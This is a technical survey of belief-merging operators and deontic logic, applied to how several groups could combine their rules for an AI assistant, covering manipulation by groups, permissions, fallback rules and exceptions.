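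Whether a merging operator satisfies Independence depends on the distance it uses. With the drastic distance, the sum operator ranks behaviors by the number of groups that accept them. A group affects the comparison of two behaviors only if it accepts one and rejects the other, so this operator satisfies both Pareto and Independence. It can do so without a dictator only because each group's ranking has just two levels.

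With the Hamming distance, the strength of a preference also counts. Suppose that groups 1 and 3 of the medical question must choose between their respective wishes, 100 (a detailed answer only) and 011 (a warning and a referral). Both have a total distance of 3, so the sum operator returns both. If group 3 now asks only for a warning (010), its wish is still closer to 011 than to 100, but the totals become 2 for 100 and 4 for 011. The operator then returns only 100, so group 3 does worse by becoming more moderate.

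### How operators do on voting tests

Haret, Pfandler and Woltran, in *Beyond IC Postulates*, translate properties of voting methods into conditions on merging operators. Many of them follow from the nine postulates, including anonymity, the absence of a dictator and several conditions about changes in the profile. The others depend on the operator or conflict with the postulates:

| Property | Informal meaning | Hamming distance | Drastic distance |
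|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | Joining the merge does not remove a behavior that the new group accepts from the result | holds | holds |
| Homogeneity | Copying every base the same number of times changes nothing | holds | holds |
| Resolvability | One more base can make any behavior in the result the only one | holds | holds |
| Condorcet's criterion | A behavior that loses no head-to-head comparison is in the result | fails | holds |
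| Reversal symmetry | A sole winner does not also win when every base becomes its negation | fails | holds |
| Monotonicity | A winner stays in the result when a base that also favors it replaces another | fails | fails |
| Majority winner | Whatever a majority puts in first place is in the result | fails | fails |

The columns cover the sum, leximax and leximin operators, which coincide for the drastic distance.

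The participation property gives groups a reason to take part. The ranking conditions behind the nine postulates imply a stronger property: by the operator's own ranking for a group, staying away never gives that group a better result. This holds even for a group that accepts nothing in the current result. If the group ranked a winner from before it joined strictly above a winner from after, the joint ranking would have to do the same, and the later one could not have won.

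Two of the failures seem harmless. In terms of the medical question, Haret and colleagues' counterexample to monotonicity starts with one group that wants a detailed answer and a warning and another that wants no warning, under a constraint that requires a detailed answer. The operators leave the warning open. If the second group is replaced by one that wants a detailed answer and has no view on the warning, the result requires the warning. This excludes a detailed answer without a warning, which the new group accepts, but no group objects to the warning any longer. The failure of the majority condition is even more reasonable. If two groups accept both ω₁ and ω₂ and a third accepts only ω₁, the condition keeps ω₂ because two of the three groups rank it first. IC2 selects only ω₁, which satisfies everyone, so no operator can meet both requirements.

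The failure of Condorcet's criterion is more troubling. In a counterexample from the same paper, again adapted to the medical question, one group wants a detailed answer, a warning and a referral (111). The other two write only ¬a, meaning no detailed answer. The constraint allows only 111 and 000. Two of the three groups are closer to 000, but the total distance is 3 for 000 and 2 for 111, so the sum operator returns 111, as does leximax. The first group outweighs the other two because it wrote three rules and they wrote one each. A group that states only what it considers essential can therefore lose influence, which gives it a reason to add rules it does not care about.

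### When lying pays

A merging operator is strategy-proof if no group can get a better result by submitting a base other than its true one. Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2007), in *The Strategy-Proofness Landscape of Merging*, assume that the group knows the operator and all the other bases. Since a base does not show how much the group likes each possible result, they measure satisfaction with an index i(K, R), where K is the true base and R the merged result. A group can manipulate the merge if some false base K′ gives

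i(K, Δμ(E ⊔ {K′})) > i(K, Δμ(E ⊔ {K})).

They define three indexes:

- The weak drastic index is 1 if the result contains at least one behavior that the group accepts, and 0 otherwise.
- The strong drastic index is 1 if the group accepts every behavior in the result, and 0 otherwise.
- The probabilistic index is the share of behaviors in the result that the group accepts.

The probabilistic index is the chance that a behavior the assistant picked at random from the merged result would be acceptable to the group.

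In their example, Marie, Alain and Pierre plan a holiday. Three digits show, in order, whether it is long, whether they go to the seaside and whether they go to the mountains, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Marie accepts 000, 001 and 111, Alain accepts 001 and 110, and Pierre accepts 000 and 110. The example has no constraint and uses the sum operator with the Hamming distance.

| Holiday | Marie's true distance | Marie's distance after lying | Alain | Pierre | True total | Total after lying |
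|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 001 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 111 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The other four holidays have totals of 3 or 4 in both cases. If Marie is honest, the result is 000, 001 and 110, so the friends may take a long seaside holiday (110), which Marie does not want. If Marie hides that 111 is acceptable, 110 is no longer close to anything on Marie's list, and the result is 000 and 001. The strong drastic index rises from 0 to 1, and the probabilistic index rises from 2/3 to 1.

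Marie's lie understates what is acceptable. Everaere and colleagues prove that no group gains by claiming to accept more than it does, under any distance-based operator and on any of the three indexes. They also show that a group that can manipulate either drastic index can do so by naming just one behavior it accepts, if the operator is sum and the distance satisfies the triangle inequality (a detour is never shorter than the direct route). Such a lie is easy to find, since the group only has to try each behavior it accepts. It may also be hard to expose, because the group does accept what it asks for.

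The main results show when merging operators resist manipulation. The single-model condition requires that the true base of the group that might lie accept exactly one behavior.

| Operator | Weak drastic index | Strong drastic index | Probabilistic index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any distance-based operator with the drastic distance | always | always | always |
| Sum, Hamming distance | with a single-model base, or with two bases and no constraint | same as for the weak index | with a single-model base |
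| Leximax, Hamming distance | not even with two bases, no constraint and a single-model base | only with two bases, no constraint and a single-model base | not even with two bases, no constraint and a single-model base |
| All maximal consistent subsets | always | always | not even with two bases, no constraint and a single-model base |

Single-model bases protect the sum operator from manipulation because of the triangle inequality. If a group reports a behavior other than the one it prefers, the total distance for its preferred behavior rises by the distance between the two. No other behavior's total can rise by more, so misreporting never improves the preferred behavior's rank.

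Leximax gives no such protection. Suppose one group wants a detailed answer and a warning (110), another wants a warning and a referral (011), and μ is again r → w. Leximax returns 010 and 111, each one letter away from both groups. If the first group pretends to oppose warnings and submits 100, leximax returns 000, 010, 110 and 111, which includes the group's true wish. The group gains by lying about the one letter on which the two groups agreed. With the sum operator the same lie backfires, because the honest result contains four behaviors including 110, while the dishonest one contains all six that μ allows. Everaere and colleagues attribute such differences to what the operators are designed to do. An arbitration operator is meant to stay close to every base, so a small change in one can change the result considerably, while a base that is far from the majority often has no effect on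 the result of a majority operator.

The drastic distance looks like the safe choice. The sum operator based on it works much like approval voting, in which voters approve as many candidates as they like and the one with the most approvals wins. Under the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, every voting method that picks a single winner from full rankings and has at least three possible winners either has a dictator or allows manipulation. Merging with the drastic distance avoids this result because it uses two-level preferences and can return several winners.

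But this protection assumes that a group is indifferent among the behaviors it rejects. Suppose a law requires a warning in every answer. Group 1 still wants 100, which is now illegal, and group 3 wants 011. The sum operator with the drastic distance returns 011. If group 1 pretends to want 110, the result is 110 and 011. Group 1 gains nothing on any of the three indexes, since it accepts neither behavior, but it would surely prefer a chance of getting its detailed answer. For such cases, Everaere and colleagues also consider an index based on the distance between the result and the nearest behavior the group accepts. On this index, neither the sum nor the leximax operator is strategy-proof with either distance, even when there are only two groups and each accepts a single behavior. Everaere and colleagues doubt that this distance matters for beliefs but allow that it may for goals, and rules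 for an assistant are more like goals.

They suggest requiring everyone to submit a single-model base when merging goals. For an AI assistant, each group would name exactly one behavior for each kind of case. This would make the sum operator strategy-proof for groups that really want only one thing. Marie, who accepts three holidays, could still choose strategically which one to name.

### When groups split or join

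A group can also influence the merge without misstating its wishes, by changing how many bases express them. In the medical question, groups 1 and 2 have identical bases. If they submit one base together, the result is the same as merging only groups 1 and 3, with one base on each side. The sum operator then leaves the question undecided, and leximax excludes what both sides asked for.

| Profile | Sum | Leximax |
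|---|---|---|
| Groups 1, 2 and 3 | 100 | 000, 110 |
| Groups 1 and 2 join | all six allowed behaviors | 000, 010, 110, 111 |
| Group 3 splits into two | all six allowed behaviors | 000, 010, 110, 111 |
| Group 3 splits into three | 011 | 010, 111 |

Under the sum operator, if groups 1 and 2 join, their preferred behavior is no longer the certain result but one of six possible results. Group 3 can produce the same outcome by splitting into two, and if it splits into three, its own preferred behavior becomes the only result. Under leximax, the result is never more than two letters from what either side wants, however many copies there are. But the number of copies still affects which compromises remain. The result is one letter from what groups 1 and 2 want when they have more bases than group 3, and one letter from what group 3 wants when it has three bases.

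A tie also lets a newcomer decide the result. If a small group that wants the assistant to do nothing (000) arrived after groups 1 and 2 had joined together, both operators would return only 000, although the two other bases reject it. If groups 1 and 2 had stayed separate, the sum operator would have returned 000 and 100.

An umbrella organization would face this problem if its members merged their rules first and submitted the result as one base. Groups 1 and 2 would agree on 100 and then together carry no more weight than group 3. IC5 and IC6 do not prevent this because they compare merges of the original bases and do not cover a second merge of the results.

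If an operator satisfies all nine postulates, its result must sometimes change when a base is copied. Under the postulates, 100 and 011 tie when only groups 1 and 3 are merged, and adding group 2, whose base is a copy of group 1's, must break the tie. Copies never change the maximum operator's result, but that operator fails IC6.

The groups could agree to count identical bases once, but this would take away group 2's vote even if it reached its view independently. Group 3 could also easily evade the rule by keeping its base and setting up a second group that asks for a warning and no detailed answer but leaves referrals open. The two bases differ, but together they end the majority's victory under the sum operator, which now returns 000, 010, 100 and 110. No operator determines who may submit a base, so the groups have to settle this before they merge.

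## What goes wrong when duties, permissions and exceptions become plain formulas?

The rules in the medical question tell the assistant to do something or not to do it, whatever the circumstances. Real rule books also permit things, make exceptions and state what to do once someone has broken a rule. Propositional logic has formulas that resemble all of these, but merging such formulas can produce results that no drafter wanted. (The worked cases in this section are new calculations unless the text names a source.)

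### The objection

Deontic logic is the study of reasoning about obligation, permission and prohibition. Rules that create these are called "norms". Hansen, Pigozzi and van der Torre (2007), in *Ten Philosophical Problems in Deontic Logic*, objected to merging norms with the standard operators, a year after Pigozzi applied merging to the discursive dilemma. Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017) repeated the objection in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*. In their view, majority rule and spreading dissatisfaction equally suit beliefs and preferences but "have nothing to say" about combining sets of norms.

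They allow that the standard operators might work for norms without conditions, but problems arise with conditional norms, such as "if the user is a minor, do not answer". They find formula-based operators more appealing for norms, but point out that choosing a coherent subset requires further information, such as an order of priority among the norms. They conclude that it is not clear whether operators that satisfy the IC postulates can properly be used for norms.

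Other researchers have been less worried. Konieczny's lecture slides, *Information Fusion and Social Choice*, list rules and laws alongside beliefs and goals as things that propositional bases can encode. Pigozzi and van der Torre recount that Alchourrón and Makinson had earlier treated each norm as a propositional formula when they studied how legal codes change, and that this work grew into belief revision. But neither example shows that the encoding preserves what matters about a norm.

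The claim about majorities comes with little argument. One possible reason for it is that lawyers usually resolve conflicts between norms without counting how many people support each side. A later paper by the same two researchers, *Arguing About Constitutive and Regulative Norms* (Pigozzi and van der Torre, 2018), mentions the authority that issued a norm, its date and how specific it is. If two countries' tax laws conflict, it normally doesn't matter how many other countries have a similar law. Groups that write rules together for an AI assistant are more like members of a legislature, who vote and look for compromises, because they are still deciding which rules to adopt. For them, the worry about conditional norms seems more serious than the worry about majorities.

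### Followed, broken or not triggered

Deontic logicians generally hold that norms have no truth values. "Warn the user" is neither true nor false because it describes nothing, unlike "The assistant warned the user." This leads to a puzzle known as Jørgensen's dilemma, because logic is usually about truth, yet people reason with norms all the time.

Merging can avoid this puzzle for unconditional rules. If a group's models are the behaviors it accepts, the formula w ("the assistant adds a warning") is true of behaviors that follow the rule and false of those that break it, so the rule itself doesn't have to be true.

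A conditional rule can be followed, broken or not triggered. Let s stand for "the assistant answers" and m for "the user is a minor". The assistant follows the rule "if the user is a minor, do not answer" by refusing a minor and breaks it by answering one. With an adult, the rule is not triggered. The material implication m → ¬s is false only when the assistant answers a minor, so it is true both when the rule is followed and when it is not triggered. Most of the trouble with fallback rules and exceptions comes from losing this distinction.

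Deontic logicians can avoid the problem by writing the rule as a pair, (m, ¬s), with the condition first and the requirement second. This approach is called input/output logic, and *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) describes it as treating conditional obligations as inference rules. But according to *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (2026), one strong variant lets the facts of the case reappear among the requirements, and it collapses into classical logic.

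### When is a set of norms coherent?

If norms are not true or false, a set of them cannot be inconsistent in the usual sense. Pigozzi and van der Torre instead call a set coherent when its demands are consistent. The difficulty is to decide in which circumstances the demands have to be consistent, and they consider several answers:

| The demands must be consistent | Problem |
|---|---|
| when no facts are given | The norms (m, s) and (m, ¬s) pass, although they require opposite things for minors |
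| in at least one situation | The same two norms pass, because they demand nothing for adults |
| in every situation | This may be too strict, since it includes impossible situations and unforeseeable accidents |
| in each situation that some norm names as its condition | Two such conditions can occur together |
| in every consistent combination of the conditions that norms name | A norm can still demand the impossible, such as (m, ¬m) |
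| with each other and with the facts | Anyone who breaks a norm makes the whole set incoherent |

They remark that, on the last definition, Adam's fall would only show that something was wrong with God's commands. Ignoring any norm that the facts already violate would fix this, but then (m, ¬m) would count as coherent again. They leave the question open.

Belief merging in effect uses one of the weakest definitions of consistency. A set of formulas is consistent if a single interpretation makes all of them true, so one situation in which nobody breaks a rule is enough. Suppose one group writes m → s, another writes m → ¬s, and there is no constraint. Both formulas are true whenever m is false, so IC2, the postulate that compatible rules are all kept, makes the merged result ¬m. The merged rules then state that no user is a minor, which does not settle the groups' disagreement about how to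 treat minors.

*Arguing About Constitutive and Regulative Norms* compares this kind of inference to wishful thinking. Someone who ought to review a paper should not conclude from this duty that they will. Similarly, an assistant should not infer a user's age from rules about how to treat minors.

The conflict appears once the constraint μ contains the fact m. The sum and leximax operators then return both answering and refusing, as expected with one group on each side. A single merge without facts may hide the groups' disagreements, so they have to put the facts of a case into μ before they merge.

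Outside information also matters because rules can conflict through a fact that none of them states. Pigozzi and van der Torre discuss an example by Cholvy and Cuppens in which an organization must keep secret documents in a safe when not in use, and must burn any document unused for five years. These rules conflict only because nobody can both keep a document and burn it, which neither rule mentions. The constraint μ is well suited to this kind of information.

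### One prohibition against many permissions

Let x stand for "the assistant gives the dose of a prescription drug". One group forbids this and writes {¬x}. Other groups explicitly permit it. A group that permits x accepts both giving the dose and withholding it, so its base has to leave x open, for instance as {x ∨ ¬x}, which is true whatever the assistant does. Taken together, the bases are consistent and equivalent to ¬x. IC2 therefore requires the merged result to be ¬x, however many groups permit x.

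This happens under every operator that satisfies IC2, including the sum, leximax, quota and DA2 operators. The majority postulate does not prevent it. That postulate requires that, with enough copies of the permitting groups, the merged result entails whatever those groups would get by merging alone. Alone, they would get a formula that is always true, and ¬x entails any such formula, so a result of ¬x meets the requirement.

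The permitting groups accept both behaviors, so when the merge selects one of them, these groups are completely satisfied on all three satisfaction indexes that Everaere and colleagues use to study manipulation. This is a reasonable defense of the result if "permits" means "does not mind". But a group may permit something because it wants users to have access to it, and such a group would object to another group's ban.

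Governatori and Mullins (2019), in *Deontic Closure and Conflict in Legal Reasoning*, distinguish weak from strong permission. An action is weakly permitted if no norm forbids it. It is strongly permitted if a norm explicitly allows it and thereby overrides a prohibition. Strong permissions can also limit other rule-makers. *Arguing About Constitutive and Regulative Norms* reports Bulygin's observation that a lower authority can no longer prohibit what a higher one has permitted. In a propositional base, an explicit permission has the same models as silence, so the merge must treat them identically under IC3, the postulate that logically equivalent inputs give equivalent results.

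The source of a permission can also affect other duties. In an example from Governatori and Mullins, people who live in Italy for more than 183 consecutive days in a year owe tax there on their worldwide income, unless a tax treaty exempts them. Anyone who is exempt for some other reason, and chooses not to pay in Italy, must declare where they do pay. The duty to declare therefore depends on whether a person's permission not to pay comes from the treaty or only from the absence of a duty.

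The permitting groups could write x to gain influence, but this would overstate their view. If two of them wrote x and one group prohibited it, the sum operator would return x. The assistant would then have to give the dose whenever someone asked, which no group wanted.

### Letters for rules in force

A better repair is to change what the letters stand for. Let f mean "a rule forbidding the assistant to give doses is in force" and g mean "a rule expressly permitting it is in force". These statements are true or false even if the rules themselves are not. The prohibiting group writes {f}, two permitting groups write {g}, and the constraint ¬(f ∧ g) prevents both rules from being in force together. The Hamming distances are as follows:

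| Rule in force | Distance to the group that forbids | Distance to each group that permits | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| prohibition only | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| permission only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| neither | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Both the sum and leximax operators now select the permission. When one group supports each rule, they do not determine which rule is in force. Majority rule is now meaningful for permissions, contrary to the objection.

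The drawback is that someone has to write the relevant parts of deontic logic into μ. In propositional logic, x and ¬x contradict each other, but f and g are unrelated statements. Without a constraint that f and g can't both hold, {f} and {g} would be compatible, so IC2 would keep both and the merged rules would forbid and permit the same thing. Another constraint has to prevent the merge from requiring and forbidding the same behavior. Governatori and Mullins assume both conditions for any consistent system of norms.

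Some principles of deontic logic are disputed, including the principle that a general ban implies a ban on each case it covers. Suppose a law forbids camping on public streets at any time. Goble argues that a camper could hardly plead that the law did not mention Thursday nights. Broome replies that the camper has broken a law against camping at any time, and that no law forbids camping on Thursday. Governatori and Mullins support Broome by adding a second norm that permits camping on Tuesdays. If a general ban always implied a ban for each day, the two norms would contradict each other, but it seems safest to conclude that camping on Tuesdays is not forbidden.

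Drafters who use letters for rules in force would have to decide whether μ states that a general ban implies every specific ban. If it does, a group that bans camping and a group that permits it on Tuesdays appear to conflict, and the merge must drop one of their rules. If it does not, both rules survive, but real conflicts can go undetected. Governatori and Mullins give the example of one rule that forbids fires in a forest and another that requires rangers to light their fires with a gas burner. Lighting a gas burner is lighting a fire, so a ranger cannot use one without breaking the ban.

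They suggest that a general ban should imply specific bans by default, unless a stronger or more specific norm overrides the inference. An integrity constraint cannot express this default, because the merged result must always satisfy the constraint. The merge also now produces only a list of rules in force, so someone still has to work out what those rules require the assistant to do in each case.

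### When the assistant has already broken a rule

A fallback rule states what to do when another rule is broken. Suppose a group has two rules, "do not reveal private data" and "if you do, tell the person". Let p mean "the assistant reveals private data" and t mean "the assistant tells the person concerned". The group writes its rules as {¬p, p → t}.

The second formula adds nothing, because p → t is automatically true when p is false. The base is therefore equivalent to {¬p}, and also to {¬p, p → ¬t}, in which the group wants the assistant to keep quiet about any leak. IC3 requires the merge to treat all three alike, so any operator that satisfies it gives the same result whether the group imposes a duty to inform or a duty to conceal.

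Now suppose the assistant has leaked the data. The leak is a fact, so μ is p, and the assistant either tells the person or doesn't. Each possibility is at distance 1 from the base, since only p has to change. The merged result therefore leaves t open, even if every group wrote the fallback rule.

The problem gets worse if the group adds a third sensible rule to avoid false alarms, "if you have not revealed any data, do not tell the person that you have", or ¬p → ¬t. The base now has a single model, in which the assistant neither leaks data nor sends a message. After a leak, not telling the person is at distance 1 from this model, and telling them is at distance 2. The sum and leximax operators therefore both select silence, which the fallback rule was meant to prevent.

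These three rules, together with the fact of the leak, have the same structure as a puzzle that Chisholm published in 1963. In a version by Prakken and Sergot, there ought to be no dog; if there is a dog, there ought to be a sign; if there is no dog, there ought to be no sign; and there is a dog. The four sentences seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. Pigozzi and van der Torre show how hard it is to preserve this in standard deontic logic, which adds an operator O for "it ought to be that". Applied to the leak, their three attempts look like this:

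- The rules become O¬p, O(¬p → ¬t) and p → Ot. The first two imply that the assistant ought not to tell the person, while the third and the leak imply that it ought to, so the set is inconsistent.
- The fallback rule becomes O(p → t). This follows from O¬p, so the rule is redundant.
- The rule against false alarms becomes ¬p → O¬t. This follows from the fact p, so now that rule is redundant.

Merging therefore has the same old problem. One response, from the end of the 1960s, is to rank all situations from best to worst. In the leak example, the best situation has no leak and no message, the second has a message but no leak, the third has both, and the worst has a leak but no message. After a leak, the assistant ought to do what it does in the best situations that contain a leak, so it ought to tell the person.

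Merging operators follow the same procedure when they select the best interpretations allowed by μ, but most of their ranking comes from the Hamming distance, which in this case gives the wrong order. If the groups submitted full rankings, as in Mata Díaz and Pino Pérez's framework, merging could preserve their fallback rules. But each group would then have to rank every interpretation, and the impossibility theorem for full rankings could apply.

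### Counting broken clauses

An easier repair is to use the DA2 operator that minimizes the total number of broken clauses. After a leak, both options break ¬p, but only silence also breaks p → t. Telling the person therefore scores 1 and silence scores 2, with or without the rule against false alarms. If two more groups write only ¬p, the scores become 3 and 4, so a fallback rule written by a single group can still decide the outcome when no other group opposes it.

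The basic formula-based operator also recovers the duty to tell, because when p is a fact, the only maximal consistent subset drops ¬p and keeps the other clauses. This supports Pigozzi and van der Torre's view that such operators are more appealing for norms.

A court case that Governatori and Mullins discuss shows why fallback rules matter when duties conflict. A company planned to use two ships to perform two contracts, but one ship sank and the company could not perform both contracts with the remaining ship. The court still held that the company had broken the contract it did not perform and ordered it to pay damages. Governatori and Mullins conclude that both obligations were in force, although nobody could have met both.

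One can treat the two contracts as two bases, each requiring performance and, failing that, damages, under the constraint that the company cannot perform both. The ordinary sum operator with the Hamming distance requires the company to perform exactly one contract and leaves the damages open. Minimizing broken clauses also requires the company to perform exactly one, but it requires damages for the other, as the court did.

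This approach again violates IC3, because the result depends on how the group divides its rules. If the group writes ¬p ∧ (p → t) as one clause, then after a leak, telling and not telling both break that clause, and the duty to tell disappears. Drafters would have to keep every fallback rule separate from the rule it backs up.

### Exceptions that turn into their opposite

Suppose a group wants the assistant to answer a certain kind of question (s), except when the user is a minor (m). The base {s, m → ¬s} is equivalent to s ∧ ¬m. The group intended the exception to restrict its first rule, but the formulas keep that rule in full and imply that the user is not a minor.

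Once m is a fact, the assistant can either answer the minor or refuse. In the base's only model, the assistant answers an adult. Answering a minor differs from that model on one letter, and refusing a minor differs on two, so answering is closer in Hamming distance and is selected. The exception therefore leads to the behavior it was meant to prevent, and this would happen even if every group had written the exception. Under the drastic distance, the two options tie.

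Adjusting the group's base to the constraint m before merging does not help. Adding m to the base makes it inconsistent, so the group drops out of the merge. Replacing the base's model with the closest one that satisfies m again gives an assistant that answers minors.

Counting broken clauses worked for the fallback rule, but here it gives a tie. Answering the minor breaks m → ¬s, and refusing breaks s, so each option scores 1. The basic formula-based operator doesn't decide between them either, because it can keep either clause but not both.

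*Cancelling and overshadowing* (van der Torre and Tan, 1995) helps explain the difference. An exception cancels an obligation, while a violation only overshadows it, so the obligation remains in force. After a leak, the rule against revealing data still counts, but both options break it equally, so the fallback rule decides. When the user is a minor, the rule to answer should no longer count, but the merging operator still penalizes breaking it.

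*DefDiode* (Tan and van der Torre, 1995) therefore uses two rankings. One orders situations by how ideal they are, to handle violations, and the other orders them by how normal they are, to handle exceptions. A merging operator has only one ranking for each profile. In this example, the Hamming distance counts the presence of a minor as a departure from what the group wants, although it is merely an unusual circumstance.

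### Three ways to repair an exception

Weighting the clauses, as Konieczny and colleagues allow, can break the tie. If m → ¬s counts double, answering the minor scores 2 and refusing scores 1, so refusing wins. This is a simple order of priority, the kind of additional information that Pigozzi and van der Torre considered necessary. But weights that work within one base may not work across several. Suppose nine other groups write only s. Refusing now scores 10 and answering still scores 2, so the assistant answers minors, even though the nine groups may never have thought about them. The exception would need a weight of at least 11 to win. A group with that much weight could override all the others on anything it called an exception.

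The group could also write a single rule, "answer exactly when the user is not a minor", or s ↔ ¬m. Its models are answering an adult and refusing a minor, so the merge gives the intended result for both kinds of user, and the base no longer implies anything about the user's age. However, the group has to foresee every exception. If it later decides that the assistant should answer a minor who is in danger, it has to rewrite the old rule and cannot just add a new one.

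Each group would also have to foresee the exceptions that the others make. Let u mean "the user is taking an exam". One group wants the assistant to answer except when the user is a minor, and writes s ↔ ¬m. Another wants it to answer except during exams, and writes s ↔ ¬u. In ordinary language, these rules combine easily into a rule that the assistant should refuse minors and people taking exams. But the two formulas together imply m ↔ u, so under IC2 the merged rules imply that users are minors exactly when they are taking an exam. For a minor who is not taking an exam, the first group's formula requires a refusal and the second group's requires an answer, so the sum and leximax operators both return a tie.

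A third option is to keep conditions out of the formulas. The groups could write a separate base for each kind of case, for example {s} for adults and {¬s} for minors, and merge the bases for each case separately. Fallback rules would work similarly, with {t} as the base for cases where the assistant has already leaked data. The standard operators then give sensible results and still satisfy all their postulates. However, ten yes-or-no facts about a case produce 1,024 combinations, and if a group leaves one out, the merge treats the group as indifferent there, although the group may have meant its general rule to apply.

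### Which parts of the objection survive

Majority rule and spreading dissatisfaction equally do not cause the failures with permissions, fallback rules and exceptions. Fallback rules and exceptions can fail with only one group, or when all the groups agree. A permission fails because there is no conflict under IC2, so the merge never weighs the groups against each other. Once the letters stand for rules in force, or each case has its own bases, counting groups and protecting the worst-served group both make sense for norms. Hansen, Pigozzi and van der Torre's claim that these ideas have no bearing on norms is therefore too strong, at least for groups that are drafting rules together.

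Their concern about conditional norms still applies. A material implication is true both when the assistant followed a rule and when the rule never applied, and IC3 prevents an operator from using the rule's wording to tell these cases apart. *Finding Common Ground for Incoherent Horn Expressions* (2022) combines conflicting rules under postulates similar to the IC postulates, but it avoids calling its formulas norms because deontic logicians typically express norms in a richer language.

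Their point about priorities also applies to exceptions. Neither the number of groups that support a general rule nor its distance from other rules shows whether it should give way to a more specific one. The drafters have to supply that information, and the method can use it only if it keeps each rule's condition separate from its requirement.

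## Which methods have been built for merging conditional and defeasible rules?

Researchers have built several merging methods that keep conditions and requirements apart, drawing on deontic logic, possibilistic logic and logic programming. These avoid many of the errors that plain formulas produce, but most of them ignore how many groups support a rule. (Worked cases without a named source are once more new calculations.)

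### Rules as pairs

Input/output logic, which Makinson and van der Torre presented in 2000, adds an output operation to rules written as pairs. This operation, written out(R, S), gives what the rules R require when the facts S hold. Booth, Kaci and van der Torre, in *Merging Rules*, illustrate it with its simplest version, which works in three steps:

1. Find every rule whose condition follows from the facts.
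2. Collect the requirements of those rules.
3. Add everything that follows logically from these requirements.

As before, s means that the assistant answers and m means that the user is a minor. ⊤ is a condition that always holds. A group that wants the assistant to answer everyone except minors writes (⊤, s) and (m, ¬s). With no facts given, the output is s. Unlike the formulas s and m → ¬s, the pairs do not imply that the user is an adult, because the operation only derives requirements from conditions. If m is given as a fact, both rules apply and the output contains both s and ¬s, so the conflict is visible but unresolved.

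Stronger output operations treat requirements as if they were new facts, so that one rule can trigger another. Pigozzi and van der Torre repeat two examples from Makinson, one where this is appropriate and one where it is not. In the first, instructions to authors require 12-point type for a text area of 25 by 15 cm, and a reference list in 10-point type whenever the text is in 12-point type. An author with that text area ought to set the references in 10-point type. In the second, John owes Peter $1,000 and ought to pay him, and if John pays, Peter ought to write a receipt. But Peter has no duty to write one until John has paid. Makinson concludes that chaining rules makes sense only if the same agent bears all the duties and the passage of time does not interfere.

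Chaining can affect whether groups disagree, though it may seem natural for an AI assistant because the assistant bears all the duties in its own rule book. Suppose one group writes "if the question is medical, add a warning", a second writes "if you add a warning, refer the user", and a third writes "if the question is medical, do not refer the user". Without chaining, a medical question calls for a warning and no referral, which is consistent. Chaining the first two rules adds a duty to refer the user, which contradicts the third.

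### Setting rules aside in each case

Pigozzi and van der Torre describe an approach for cases where the rules' output contradicts itself or the facts. It looks for sets of rules whose output is consistent with the facts, but would become inconsistent if any other rule were added. There may be several such sets. The bold output contains whatever at least one of them requires, and the cautious output contains only what all of them require.

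This handles fallback rules well. Let p again stand for a leak of private data and t for telling the person concerned. The rules are (⊤, ¬p), (p, t) and (¬p, ¬t), and the assistant has leaked the data. The first rule requires ¬p, which contradicts the leak, so the only qualifying set drops that rule and keeps the other two. Both outputs then require the assistant to tell the person, whereas the sum and leximax operators led to silence.

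Rules within a qualifying set can also jointly imply a duty that none of them implies alone. In an example by Horty, Smith ought to fight in the army or do alternative service, and ought not to fight in the army, so Smith ought to do alternative service. If two groups had each written one of these rules, the pooled rules would give the same conclusion.

But pooling ignores how many groups support each rule, as it did with plain clauses. Let q mean that the question is medical. Two groups write (q, s) and a third writes (q, ¬s). For a medical question, the qualifying sets are {(q, s)} and {(q, ¬s)}. The bold output contains both answering (s) and not answering (¬s), while the cautious output requires neither. Keeping duplicates in the pool would not change this, because the two sets would still disagree. Choosing the set with the most rules would restore the majority, but a group could then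 gain influence by writing the same rule several times in different words.

The exception for minors ends in the same kind of tie, because one qualifying set contains (⊤, s) and the other contains (m, ¬s). A priority order can break the tie by selecting the preferred sets before the operation compares their outputs. To resolve every conflict, the order generally has to rank all the rules strictly. Pigozzi and van der Torre note that philosophers dispute whether this is possible, because some moral requirements may be incomparable. Their example is Sartre's student, who must choose between caring for his ailing mother and leaving to join the war.

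### Removing conflicts from the rule book

The case-by-case approach leaves contradictory rules in place. Booth and colleagues instead want a merged rule book without conflicts, so they must first define when a set of rules is consistent. A set is weakly consistent if, for each rule, the whole set gives consistent output when exactly that rule's condition holds. It is strongly consistent if its output is consistent whenever the circumstances are consistent. The rules (q, s) and (m, ¬s) are weakly but not strongly consistent, because they conflict when a minor asks a medical question.

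With the simplest output operation, these definitions treat exceptions and violations very differently. The general rule (⊤, s) and its exception (m, ¬s) fail both tests because together they require opposite things for minors. The three rules about private data pass both. After a leak, they require the assistant not to leak and to tell the person. It is too late to meet the first requirement, but the two don't contradict each other. If the operation chains rules, however, the private data rules fail too, because the ban on leaks triggers the rule against false alarms, which forbids telling the person, while the fallback rule requires it.

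Booth and colleagues remove conflicts by consolidation, an operation they adapt from Booth and Richter's work on belief bases with degrees. It finds the maximal strongly consistent subsets of the pooled rules, selects one or more of them, and keeps the rules that appear in every selected subset. They prove that an operation has this form exactly when it meets three conditions. The first two are that the result must be consistent and must contain only rules from the pool. The third is that for each dropped rule, some consistent set of pooled rules that includes the whole result must become inconsistent when that rule is added.

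Even so, consolidation can remove too much. Suppose the pool contains "medical question: answer", "minor: refuse" and "if you answer, add a warning". The warning rule belongs to both maximal subsets, but the other two rules belong to only one each. If the selection treats the subsets equally, only the warning rule remains. The merged rules then no longer require an answer to adults' medical questions, although the conflict concerned only minors. The case-by-case approach would still require one. A human drafter would probably narrow the first rule to "medical question from an adult: answer", but consolidation can only keep or drop whole rules.

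### Sorting rules into layers

To decide which rules give way, Booth and colleagues sort each rule book into layers, without asking the drafters for priorities. Their algorithm runs in rounds:

1. Take each remaining rule in turn, suppose that its condition holds, and work out what all the remaining rules then require.
2. If these requirements are consistent with each other and with the condition, mark the rule.
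3. Remove all the marked rules together as one layer, and start the next round with the rest.

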